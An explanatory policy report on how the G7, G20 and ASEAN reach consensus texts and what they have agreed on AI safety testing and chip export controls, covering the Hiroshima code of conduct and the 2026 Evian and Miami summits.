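# The G7, the G20 and ASEAN as venues for agreements on AI safety research and export controls

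## What are the G7, the G20 and ASEAN, and what kinds of agreement can they make?

The Group of Seven (G7), the Group of Twenty (G20) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are groups of governments whose leaders meet at least once a year and issue joint texts. All three work by consensus, meaning that a text passes if no member formally objects. All three have also adopted texts on artificial intelligence (AI), which makes them possible venues for agreements between governments to study the dangers of AI together, or on who may buy the chips that AI runs on.

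The three have little in common legally. ASEAN is an international organisation with a founding treaty, a headquarters and a staff. The G7 and the G20 are closer to a regular series of meetings.

### The three groups

The G7 grew out of the oil crisis of the 1970s. France hosted the first summit at Rambouillet in 1975, with West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977. Russia joined in 1998, and the group called itself the G8 until the others excluded Russia in 2014 over Crimea. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The Foreign Ministry counts seven members and treats the European Union as represented, while the French Treasury's *France’s G7 Presidency in 2026* describes the EU as a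 member too.

The G7 has no staff of its own, so it depends on its presidency, which a different member holds each year. That member hosts the group, sets its agenda, writes the first drafts, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite. France, which holds the presidency in 2026, planned seven ministerial tracks, including one for digital matters, and almost sixty working groups. Each leader has a sherpa, an official who negotiates the summit text for them.

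The G20 is younger and much broader than the G7. Finance ministers and central bankers started it in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government took it over in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Its members are nineteen countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*, they account for about 85 percent of world economic output and two-thirds of the world's people. Like the G7, the G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency rotates every year. South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, explains on its G20 page that the nineteen countries are divided into five groups of up to four. A different group takes its turn each year, and the countries within it have an equal claim to the presidency. A "troika" of the past, present and next presidencies is supposed to keep the work continuous.

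That arrangement is under some strain. The United States took over the presidency on 1 December 2025. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists its three themes as lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. Washington also disinvited South Africa, which held the previous presidency. As of 30 October 2026, the American list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December left out South Africa and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa remains a member, since a presidency has no recognised power to expel anyone. But the host decides who is invited, and because the G20 has no charter or headquarters, being left out can have nearly the same effect as expulsion for a year. Sidiropoulos's *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (2025) warned that the ban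 sets a precedent for later presidencies and puts the usefulness of the troika in doubt.

Five Southeast Asian countries founded ASEAN on 8 August 1967 to keep the peace among themselves and help their economies grow. The January 2026 reprint of its Charter lists eleven member states (ASEAN, 2007), the newest being Timor-Leste, which joined on 26 October 2025. Article 3 of the Charter gives ASEAN legal personality, so it can hold assets and sign agreements in its own name (Centre for International Law, 2019). A Secretary-General, who serves a single five-year term, runs its secretariat in Jakarta. Members fund the secretariat in equal shares, so Timor-Leste, by far the smallest economy in the group, owes as much as Singapore. Presumably this keeps the budget close to what the poorest members can afford, which could limit funding for new regional bodies.

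ASEAN's presidency, called the chair, passes each year to the next country in English alphabetical order. Myanmar was due to follow Malaysia in 2026, but its army seized power in 2021, and in 2023 ASEAN's leaders gave that year to the Philippines instead. The Philippines handed the chair to Singapore for 2027 at the close of the November 2026 summit in Manila, as reported in Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

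| | G7 | G20 | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also takes part | The seven G7 states, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye; the EU and the African Union | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam |
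| Secretariat | None | None | Jakarta |
| 2023 | Japan | India | Indonesia |
| 2024 | Italy | Brazil | Laos |
| 2025 | Canada | South Africa | Malaysia |
| 2026 | France | United States | Philippines |
| 2027 | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |

Every G7 state is also in the G20, so anything the G20 adopts has the consent of the whole G7. The G20 also includes China and Russia, so a G7 agreement does not imply the consent of the whole G20. The G20 is the only one of the three groups that includes both the United States and China, and its members must overcome the widest disagreements to adopt a text. Indonesia is the only ASEAN state in the G20, and no ASEAN state is in the G7.

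Some places that are very important to chip production have no seat of their own in these groups. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI processors, belongs to none of them. The Netherlands, home of the company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, is represented only through the EU.

Unusually, the United States holds the G20 and G7 presidencies in consecutive years, with the G20 in 2026 and the G7 in 2027. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and will hold its summit on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

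### From chair's statement to treaty

Who backs a summit text and whether any work continues after the summit are better guides to the text's strength than its title.

The chair's statement is the weakest by that measure. The presidency issues it in its own name when members do not all accept every paragraph. All three groups can produce one, and it commits only the chair. India issued one after the G20 finance ministers' meeting of February 2023, because Russia and China would not accept two paragraphs related to the war in Ukraine. The ASEAN chair issues one after every summit, so in ASEAN a chair's statement is not in itself a sign of disagreement.

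Every member agrees to a ministerial statement, but only through its minister for the subject concerned. All three groups also issue these statements, often several a year. The G20's most recent ministerial text on technology is the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text on emerging technologies that ministers adopted on 2 September 2026. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that archives G20 documents, lists the innovation ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September.

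The next level up is the leaders' declaration, or communiqué, a political text that all members adopt and that has no legal force. Its weight comes from the rank of the people who agreed to it. A ministry that wants money or a new law can point to a promise its own head of government has made, and sometimes this works. In 2021 the G20 agreed on a global minimum tax for companies, which individual countries then had to write into their own laws. The Council on Foreign Relations says that G20 agreements can shape rules and norms, but that carrying them out depends on each state's political will. That will is often missing. Sidiropoulos reports that a review of the G20's work, run by South Africa during its presidency, found too little follow-through when there was no immediate crisis.

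Sometimes leaders use a declaration to create a body. Such a declaration has no more legal force than any other, but it belongs higher on the ladder because it leaves people whose job is to continue the work. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board this way in 2009, and ASEAN's leaders set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) the same way on 26 October 2025. The G7's best-known creation is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. No treaty obliges governments to follow those standards, but many have rewritten their laws to meet them because foreign banks grow wary of customers from listed countries.

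The Task Force is probably the best reason to take non-binding agreements seriously. It is less clear that its approach would work for AI, because it relies on pressure from banks that have their own reasons to avoid risky clients, and no one has quite the same role in the market for chips or models.

A treaty is the only one of these instruments that is legally binding, and it binds only the states that have accepted it, usually by ratification. Of the three groups, only ASEAN can produce treaties. Its Charter is a treaty, which Cambodia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ASEAN Charter* (2021) describes as a legally binding agreement among the ten states that were then members. Article 41 of the Charter also allows ASEAN to conclude agreements with outside countries and organisations. The treaty that matters most for AI is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), signed on 14 November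 2026. G7 or G20 countries can sign a treaty with one another, but they would do so as separate states, and the group would not be a party.

Treaties are slow to take effect because governments usually have to ratify them after signing. Leaders signed the ASEAN Charter in November 2007, and it took effect in December 2008, once all ten members had ratified it. To reduce delays, a rule known as ASEAN Minus X lets some members start carrying out an economic commitment before the others. Article 21 of the Charter limits the rule to the implementation of economic commitments and requires members to agree by consensus before using it, so one government can still block its use.

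A treaty can be binding without anyone enforcing it. ASEAN has procedures for settling disputes, including a protocol for its economic agreements. If a dispute remains unresolved after these, Article 26 of the ASEAN Charter refers it to the ASEAN Summit, which also handles serious breaches of the Charter. The Summit consists of the leaders of all the members, including the accused member, and normally decides by consensus. If the leaders cannot agree, Article 20 lets them choose another way to reach a decision, but this offers only limited help against a member determined to block one.

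### Licences, chips and safety research

An export control is a national law requiring a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Many exporting states compare their lists in a separate group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but each government issues or refuses its own licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls and decides on licences.

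The most important item on the American list for this report is the AI chip, an advanced processor used to train or run large AI models. The controls apply to chips above set performance levels, so two chips from the same factory can fall under different rules, and a manufacturer may design a chip to perform just below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital group wants forty servers full of such chips to help its doctors read X-rays, and American rules require a licence for sales to its country. The American seller, rather than the hospital, applies to BIS. The application lists the servers, their number and value, the buyer, the eventual user and the purpose. Officials then try to work out whether the hospital is genuine, who owns it, and whether reading X-rays takes that much computing power. They can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, for example that the hospital does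 not resell the servers.

They most fear diversion, the movement of a controlled chip through a permitted country to a buyer who could not have been licensed. If the "hospital" is a shell company that reships the crates a week after they arrive, BIS has to trace them abroad, where it depends heavily on local customs officers. This is one reason the attitude of transit countries matters to the country that wrote the rule.

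Export controls are harder to apply to remote access. A company can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over a network without any chip entering the company's own country. The renter gets much of the benefit of owning the hardware, and a rule written for shipments may not apply.

Since June 2026, export controls have also affected AI models, particularly frontier models, which are the most capable at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, and a frontier model from 2023 would be unremarkable today. Models are hard to control at a border because a company can send one abroad as a file or let foreigners use it over the internet.

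Safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of AI systems. It includes tests of models, called evaluations. For example, a team might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack and record how often this works and what prevents it. A declaration that developers should test their models is not itself safety research, though it may lead to some.

Two questions therefore apply to each forum. The first is whether it produces safety research, meaning that somebody runs a test, shares a method or receives money because of what the members agreed. The second is whether it shapes what may be exported, meaning that a government writes, tightens or loosens a licence rule, or enforces one differently, because of a text it accepted there.

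## How do members who disagree arrive at one text?

For most G7 and G20 texts, the presidency circulates a draft and officials bargain over the wording for months, settling much of the politics before the leaders arrive. Ministers or leaders then adopt the wording that remains.

### From first draft to adoption

The agenda settles much of the text before members negotiate it. By South Africa's presidency in 2025, the G20 had twenty-two working groups and three task forces (Romero and Patrick, 2025, *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*). In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced only four working groups for 2026. A subject without a working group will often have no draft paragraph, so a member that cares about it has to persuade everyone else to add one, whereas a year earlier it only had to stop them from deleting it.

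Sherpas go through the leaders' draft in several rounds, and working groups of officials do the same for ministers' texts. For the Miami summit, the sherpas first met in December 2025 and held their second drafting session in Washington on 29 and 30 June 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Igor Patrick, 2026) quotes two anonymous delegates who said that the Americans at the Washington session wanted the draft to drop its passages on gender, poverty and the energy transition, and to deal only with immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade".

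By convention, negotiators put square brackets around words that someone has not yet accepted. If one delegation wants to write that AI developers "shall" publish their test results and another prefers "should", both words stay in the draft, in brackets, until one side gives way or they agree on different wording.

Drafts can grow during negotiation. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, counted 7,770 words and 136 commitments in the second draft of the Johannesburg declaration, which dates from after 16 October 2025. The version adopted on 22 November had 10,940 words and 195 commitments. Presumably, negotiators often find it easier to add a paragraph for an unhappy member than to remove one that another member wants.

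The hardest disputes stay open until the last days. On 4 December 2026, Marat Berdyev, Russia's ambassador for G20 affairs, called the Miami summit's draft declaration well advanced but said that members still disagreed on trade, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The sherpas' final round was due on 11 and 12 December, two days before the summit, according to Life.ru's *Последний раунд перед Майами* (2026). Citing the newspaper Izvestia, Life.ru reported that the United States wants the other members to accept unilateral trade restrictions against unfair competition, and that it wants to revise the most-favoured-nation rule, under which members of the World Trade Organization give one another equal trade terms. These reports come from the Russian press, and Russia is a party to the negotiation, so their account of American aims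 needs some caution.

Sometimes members reach a late bargain by agreeing on a sentence that describes their disagreement. At Bali in 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, G20 leaders declared that "most members strongly condemned the war" and added that there were "other views and different assessments". Russia could accept this wording because it accurately described the members' positions.

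Adoption itself is usually a formality, in which the host asks whether anyone objects.

### When members still disagree

The simplest way to handle a dispute is to leave the subject out. France built the agenda of the G7's Evian summit, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage or on which the other members could not accept its position. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) gives four examples: climate change, the future of the trading system, monetary and financial stability, and broad governance of digital technology. The leaders therefore did not take up stronger public rules for AI development, although they had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies. Omissions are hard to study afterwards because the adopted text does not show whether members fought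 over a missing subject or never raised it.

When members want to mention a subject, a qualifier such as "where appropriate" makes agreement easier. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), adopted at Evian, the leaders asked the group's cyber experts to "as appropriate, enhance information sharing" in light of recent developments in frontier models. The statement does not define when sharing is appropriate, so each government can decide for itself and can share nothing without breaking the commitment.

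A single adjective can also let members who disagree accept the same text. The Evian leaders called on countries to avoid "arbitrary" export restrictions. At the end of August, G20 finance ministers urged them to avoid "unnecessary" ones, in the U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026). Both groups were mainly concerned with supplies such as energy and fertiliser. But no government considers its own controls arbitrary or unnecessary, so the United States could accept both sentences without changing any of its chip licences.

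Another method is to split one communiqué into several short texts. A member unhappy with one page of a long document can hold up all of it, and the single document G7 leaders issued at Apulia in 2024 ran to almost 20,000 words. For Canada's summit at Kananaskis in June 2025, the G7 Research Group's *2025 Kananaskis Summit* (2025) lists seven short texts instead, on subjects including critical minerals, wildfires, migrant smuggling and AI. Canada dealt with Ukraine and China in a separate G7 *Chair's Summary* (2025). The G7 Research Group found that all the leaders had agreed to some passages in the summary, so it was not purely Canada's own view.

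The G7 leaders, including Donald Trump, adopted nine declarations at Evian, so France did not need to issue a chair's summary instead. Before the summit, European officials had doubted that members could agree on joint statements about the most contentious issues, according to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026). France had also let partner countries send representatives to the sherpas' meetings, and each partner could choose which declarations to support. The table uses the count in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026).

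| Evian declaration | Commitments | Partner countries in support |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | 35 | Australia |
| International partnerships | 33 | None listed |
| Drug smuggling | 25 | Brazil, South Korea |
| Geopolitical issues | 22 | None listed |
| Economic growth | 21 | Egypt, Kenya, South Korea |
| Online safety of minors | 14 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Cancer | 13 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
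| Ebola | 11 | Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Migrant smuggling | 8 | Kenya, South Korea |

India supported the declarations on health and on children but did not join those on growth and minerals, which members had written with China in mind. IDDRI, a French policy institute, describes the results of involving partners as mixed. Separate declarations keep disagreement over a hard text from holding up the easy ones, but they may also make trades harder, because a member can no longer accept a paragraph it dislikes in exchange for another in the same document.

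A presidency that wants to keep a disputed subject but cannot get everyone to agree can issue a chair's statement, as India did in February 2023. The United States did this after G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. According to a footnote to the title, every member present agreed to the statement except China, which objected to four of its seventeen paragraphs. One is about the Strait of Hormuz and current wars, two are about global economic imbalances, and one is about restructuring the debts of countries in difficulty. In the first paragraph on imbalances, the other ministers told countries with excessive surpluses to stop holding down consumption at home and relying too much on exports, which would explain China's objection to it.

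China recorded no objection to the paragraphs that mention AI, in which the ministers welcomed investment in AI and computing, acknowledged that AI's risks need attention, and looked forward to a Financial Stability Board paper on adopting AI responsibly. A chair's statement with a precise footnote can be more informative than a full consensus text because it shows exactly where members disagreed. That same week, China accepted the innovation ministers' statement in full, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported, so it was not refusing American texts in general.

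South Africa went further in November 2025 by getting the Johannesburg declaration adopted over American objections. US officials had reportedly refused to negotiate in many of the preparatory meetings and objected to terms such as "energy transition" and "equity". The United States then became the first G20 member to send no delegation to a summit. South African officials said that Washington had also pressed them not to adopt a declaration in its absence, according to *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott* (Sasipornkarn, 2025). Envoys finished the draft on Friday 21 November, and the leaders adopted it the next day at the start of the summit rather than at the end.

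Whether this was consensus is doubtful. Kirton calls the text a consensus declaration of the twenty members who took part, but Argentina, one of the twenty, did not join it. In *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025), the Argentine Foreign Ministry complains that the host "deemed" the declaration adopted without the agreement of all members. Argentina is the better authority on its own position, so if consensus means that no member formally objects, the Johannesburg declaration was not adopted by consensus.

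The declaration still stands because the G20 has no court or secretariat that could annul it. Sidiropoulos concludes that staying away does not give a state a veto. However, Rubio gave South Africa's disregard for American objections as one reason for excluding it from the G20 in 2026. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the charge that his country had undermined consensus, according to SAnews' *Lamola responds to US criticism, defends SA's G20 Presidency*.

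Control of the guest list is the most direct of these tools, since an absent government cannot object at the meeting. In 2022 the G7 states pressed Indonesia to keep Russia out of the Bali summit. President Joko Widodo refused, and the members had to find wording that Russia could accept. In 2026, by contrast, the United States excluded South Africa. At Asheville it counted only the agreement of members "present", and its six guest countries included the Netherlands and Singapore, both of which matter to the chip trade.

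G7 hosts use invitations in a similar way. France invited Kenya to Evian instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to boycott the summit if South Africa came, according to Chatham House. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, later asked Washington to let South Africa attend the Miami summit. South Africa's ambassador to the United States said on 26 October that Pretoria had moved on and was already talking to Britain about 2027, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). Romero and Patrick warn that if exclusion becomes normal, other hosts will retaliate when their turn comes.

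### ASEAN's written rules

The G7 and the G20 follow custom, but ASEAN has its rules in a treaty. Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus. During consultation, officials sound out every member, often privately, before a proposal reaches a formal meeting. Governments that dislike the proposal can then stop or change it without refusing in public, so outsiders rarely see an ASEAN proposal fail.

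The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* lets each of ASEAN's three ministerial councils, for political and security, economic, and socio-cultural affairs, set its own rules of procedure (Article 21). It also lets the leaders choose a way of deciding other than consensus, but majority voting has not become a habit. Even admitting a new member requires consensus among the leaders (Article 6).

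Consensus works alongside the principle of non-interference in members' internal affairs, set out in Article 2. This principle discourages members from proposing anything that would judge or override another member's domestic law. It probably makes it easier to agree on a shared method for testing AI models than on a rule about which models a government must keep off its market.

Myanmar has strained both principles since the 2021 coup. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* argues that ASEAN needs to work out the limits of consensus and consider other decision rules for contentious issues.

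The ASEAN Minus X formula is the main exception to ASEAN moving at the speed of its slowest member. Suppose all eleven states accept a commitment to recognise one another's digital identity systems, but three have no working system yet. If everyone agrees to use the formula, eight can begin and the three can join when they are ready. The three have still accepted the commitment, so the formula does not help when a member is opposed. Fulcrum reports that suggestions to extend it beyond economic commitments have so far been unsuccessful. A digital trade treaty such as DEFA fits the formula fairly well, but cooperation on AI safety research would qualify only if it were treated as an economic commitment.

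### Is the result only the lowest common denominator?

Critics of consensus say that it yields only the lowest common denominator. Because any member can block any sentence, each sentence ends up about as strong as the least willing member will tolerate. By this argument, a larger and more varied group should produce weaker texts.

Defenders answer that a modest text accepted by rivals can be worth more than a strong one accepted only by allies, and that its wording may later appear in national laws. Angeles and Yusingco, in *ASEAN Charter: deepening constitutionalism in Southeast Asia*, credit consensus and non-interference for the resilience of ASEAN, whose members include an absolute monarchy, republics and a state under military influence. Without these rules, some members might not have stayed.

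The Johannesburg summit came close to testing the critics' argument, because the most reluctant member, the United States, walked out. The others kept language that Washington opposed, and the text got longer. Yet Kirton found that most of its commitments were weak and largely promised to continue what members were already doing. Sidiropoulos saw divisions among the remaining members too, over climate change, sustainable development and women's rights. So American opposition cannot have been the only thing keeping the commitments weak.

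Evian fits the critics' argument better, but only in part. France left out the subjects that the critics would expect. But on critical minerals, where every G7 member worries about depending on China, the leaders made 35 commitments, 31 of which Kirton classes as ambitious. Kirton is judging the wording, and the minerals alliance that the leaders announced is non-binding. Still, consensus can produce a substantial text when the members' interests coincide.

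"Common denominator" is also slightly misleading because it suggests a neutral minimum, whereas a text can move towards what some members want without getting shorter. The Kananaskis statement on AI was quite long, with 47 commitments, but the G7 Research Group found that only eight acknowledged any risk, a deliberate shift from the emphasis on risks at the 2018 Charlevoix summit.

The evidence favours the defenders on bringing in rivals, at least for the G20. Russia accepted the Bali text, and China did not block the AI paragraphs at Asheville. The G7 cannot offer this because, according to IDDRI, China regards it as a hostile club. It is less clear how much the rivals' agreement is worth. Romero and Patrick concede that the criticism of the G20 as a "talk shop" has some merit, but reply that it was never meant to carry out policy. Its members prepare positions there and then pursue them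 at home or in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund.

The best support for the claim that later laws reuse the wording comes from outside AI, from the global minimum tax and the standards against money laundering. In both cases a specialised body wrote detailed rules that legislators could adapt: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the tax and the Financial Action Task Force for money laundering. Legislators can copy very little from a request to share information "as appropriate". The closest parallel in AI is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which EU lawmakers followed closely in their AI Act.

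## What has the G7 agreed on AI?

G7 leaders first dealt with AI at length in 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada. The G7 Research Group counts 24 commitments on AI from that summit, 21 of them about risks, and only two from the next four summits. Leaders returned to the subject at Hiroshima in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed, and made six commitments. They made 25 at Apulia in 2024 and 47 at Kananaskis in 2025.

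Counts like these can mislead. A third of the Charlevoix commitments promoted gender equality. The Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's most detailed text on the dangers of AI, came out five months after the Hiroshima summit, so it presumably isn't counted in that year's total.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 to promote guardrails for advanced AI worldwide, according to National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). On 30 October 2023 they welcomed its two main documents, eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that expands them into eleven actions for developers. Digital ministers endorsed a wider package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The package included principles for "all AI actors", not only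 the companies that build the systems.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". In practice this mostly means companies, although universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse the code too. The code sets no threshold for what counts as advanced, such as an amount of computing power, so developers have to judge for themselves whether it applies to them.

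Much of the 2023 code is about testing. Developers should test a system themselves and have it tested independently, at several stages and particularly before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm. Developers should check whether the system makes it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, can find and exploit software flaws, or could interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also check for bias, disinformation and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. After release, they should keep looking for weaknesses and misuse, for example by paying outsiders who report problems.

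Under the next group of actions, which covers reporting, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of its safety tests, known limitations and red-teaming results. They should only "work towards" sharing information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another, governments and researchers. The code sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no office to receive the report.

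The code recommends that developers protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It recommends secure storage, limits on staff access and a programme for detecting insider threats. Developers should also add watermarks or similar signals to AI-generated material where this is technically feasible, so that people can recognise it. The signal should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

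Under the code, developers should also prioritize research on reducing risks and invest in tools to do so. This research can include work on privacy, copyright and the protection of children, and the code doesn't specify an amount or share of spending. A company could therefore meet this part of the code without studying any of the more extreme dangers on the testing list. The remaining actions concern internal risk policies, AI for problems such as climate change and disease, technical standards, and the handling of training data.

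None of this is compulsory. In places the code uses the word "commit", but companies that have not endorsed it have made no commitment, and it contains no penalty for companies that endorse it and then don't comply.

G7 members probably could not have agreed on how to put the eleven actions into their own laws. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the code came out, while the EU was still finishing its binding AI Act, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted. The drafters allowed for these differences by letting jurisdictions carry out the actions in their own ways. A voluntary code was also easy for companies to accept. The American developer Inflection AI endorsed it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, partly because it built on commitments companies had already made at the White House in July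 2023.

The G7 presented the code as a stopgap for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Three years later, governments have done so only in part. The EU passed its AI Act but has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

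The governments took on one task themselves, proposing ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code. This led to a reporting framework, run with the OECD, through which developers publish answers about their own practices.

### From Apulia to Kananaskis

The G7 leaders still gave the code a prominent place at Apulia in June 2024. They promised to develop a "brand" to support it, presumably a mark that companies following the code could display. They also agreed to make their approaches to governing AI more compatible and to have their national AI institutes coordinate more closely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence*.

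At Apulia, leaders also asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work, including retraining for people whose jobs would change. They encouraged competition authorities to watch the AI industry, and encouraged more states to endorse existing declarations on responsible military use of AI. They wrote that AI used in the courts must not interfere with judges' decisions. They also promised to help small firms adopt AI, which became one of their main themes a year later.

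The G7's *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), issued at Kananaskis, was mainly about getting more people to use AI. Its commitments are for governments to carry out, mainly for the benefit of small businesses and developing countries. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find uses for AI in public services, and the members set up a network to share the resulting tools. Leaders promised small firms a roadmap with access to computing power, examples of successful use and exchanges of skilled workers. They gave ministers until the end of 2025 to write a work plan on AI and energy.

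Leaders made no direct requests of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. They mentioned the Hiroshima process several times, but as a way to win the trust of businesses and consumers who might otherwise hesitate to use AI. For example, they promised to publish a toolkit for firms deploying AI and to make the reporting framework better known.

The wording also changed. The code was written to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". At Kananaskis the leaders instead wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and "safe" appeared only in the title of the 2024 plan for the workplace. A single adjective is limited evidence, but negotiators choose these phrases carefully, and the new one has remained in use.

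The G7's industry, digital and technology ministers reported that by December 2025 they had held a series of workshops on AI in government and were building a shared catalogue of open-source tools (G7, 2025). This cooperation is practical, but it has little to do with the dangers that the code describes.

### What leaders adopted at Evian

Two events in the spring of 2026 put the most capable models back on the agenda. Kirton writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) that all the leaders were shocked by Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release showed how vulnerable their computer systems were. Then, on 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Bitter writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) that Anthropic shut them down worldwide.

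Digital ministers had done preparatory work in Paris on 29 May. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they recognised that AI systems may carry "certain risks" from design flaws or weak cybersecurity, and that malicious people could misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that France had failed to get the United States to join the declaration at its own AI summit in 2025. The United States did sign the 2026 declaration, including its list of AI risks, which was progress by comparison.

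The G7 leaders' main passage on frontier models is one paragraph in their Evian statement on economic growth. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. Ministers are to do this with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. The leaders did not ask for a report or set a date.

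Some news coverage made the request sound firmer than the adopted wording, which ministers can fulfil by holding a conversation. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that officials would be "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, which suggests a study with findings.

After G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis, such as an AI-assisted attack on several banks at once, to find out who would have to call whom. The group has not announced a date.

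In the same paragraph, the leaders asked the G7 cyber expert group to share information and identify good practice. The group's members come from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, and it deals with the security of the financial system rather than cybersecurity in general. It had already issued a statement on AI in autumn 2025, in which it encouraged governments to monitor developments and address new cyber risks, as HM Treasury (2025) summarised it. The leaders therefore asked the group for more of the work it was already doing and added a reference to frontier models. They separately encouraged national cybersecurity agencies to communicate more with one another within existing G7 groups.

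The leaders were more specific about children. In the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), they called on companies offering chatbots to act "in a timely manner" to build in protective default settings, including parental controls and ways of checking a user's age. They also wrote that online services "must" detect and remove AI-generated sexual images of children, and described the ban on such material as a "non-negotiable principle" in developing AI. This is about the strongest language on AI in any G7 leaders' text, no doubt partly because nobody wants to argue against the ban. The leaders gave their ministers until the end of 2026 to assess progress.

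The call does not promise to harmonise regulation, although Tanner and colleagues list a move from separate national regulations towards a harmonised framework among the commitments, and the Policy Center for the New South describes the outcome in much the same words. The leaders left each country to act on age checks within its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The call also mentions shared evaluations of AI models, but only in relation to the safety of minors.

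Tanner and colleagues found that none of the Evian leaders' texts mentions the Hiroshima AI Process. The omission is striking because the digital ministers had praised the process's revised reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. The texts do not show why it was left out. Leaders may have thought the ministers' praise sufficient, or somebody may have wanted the reference removed.

### The session with AI executives

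On the last day of the summit, the leaders held a working session with the heads of AI companies. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026). Executives from Salesforce, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI also attended. Kirton knows of only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a summit, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

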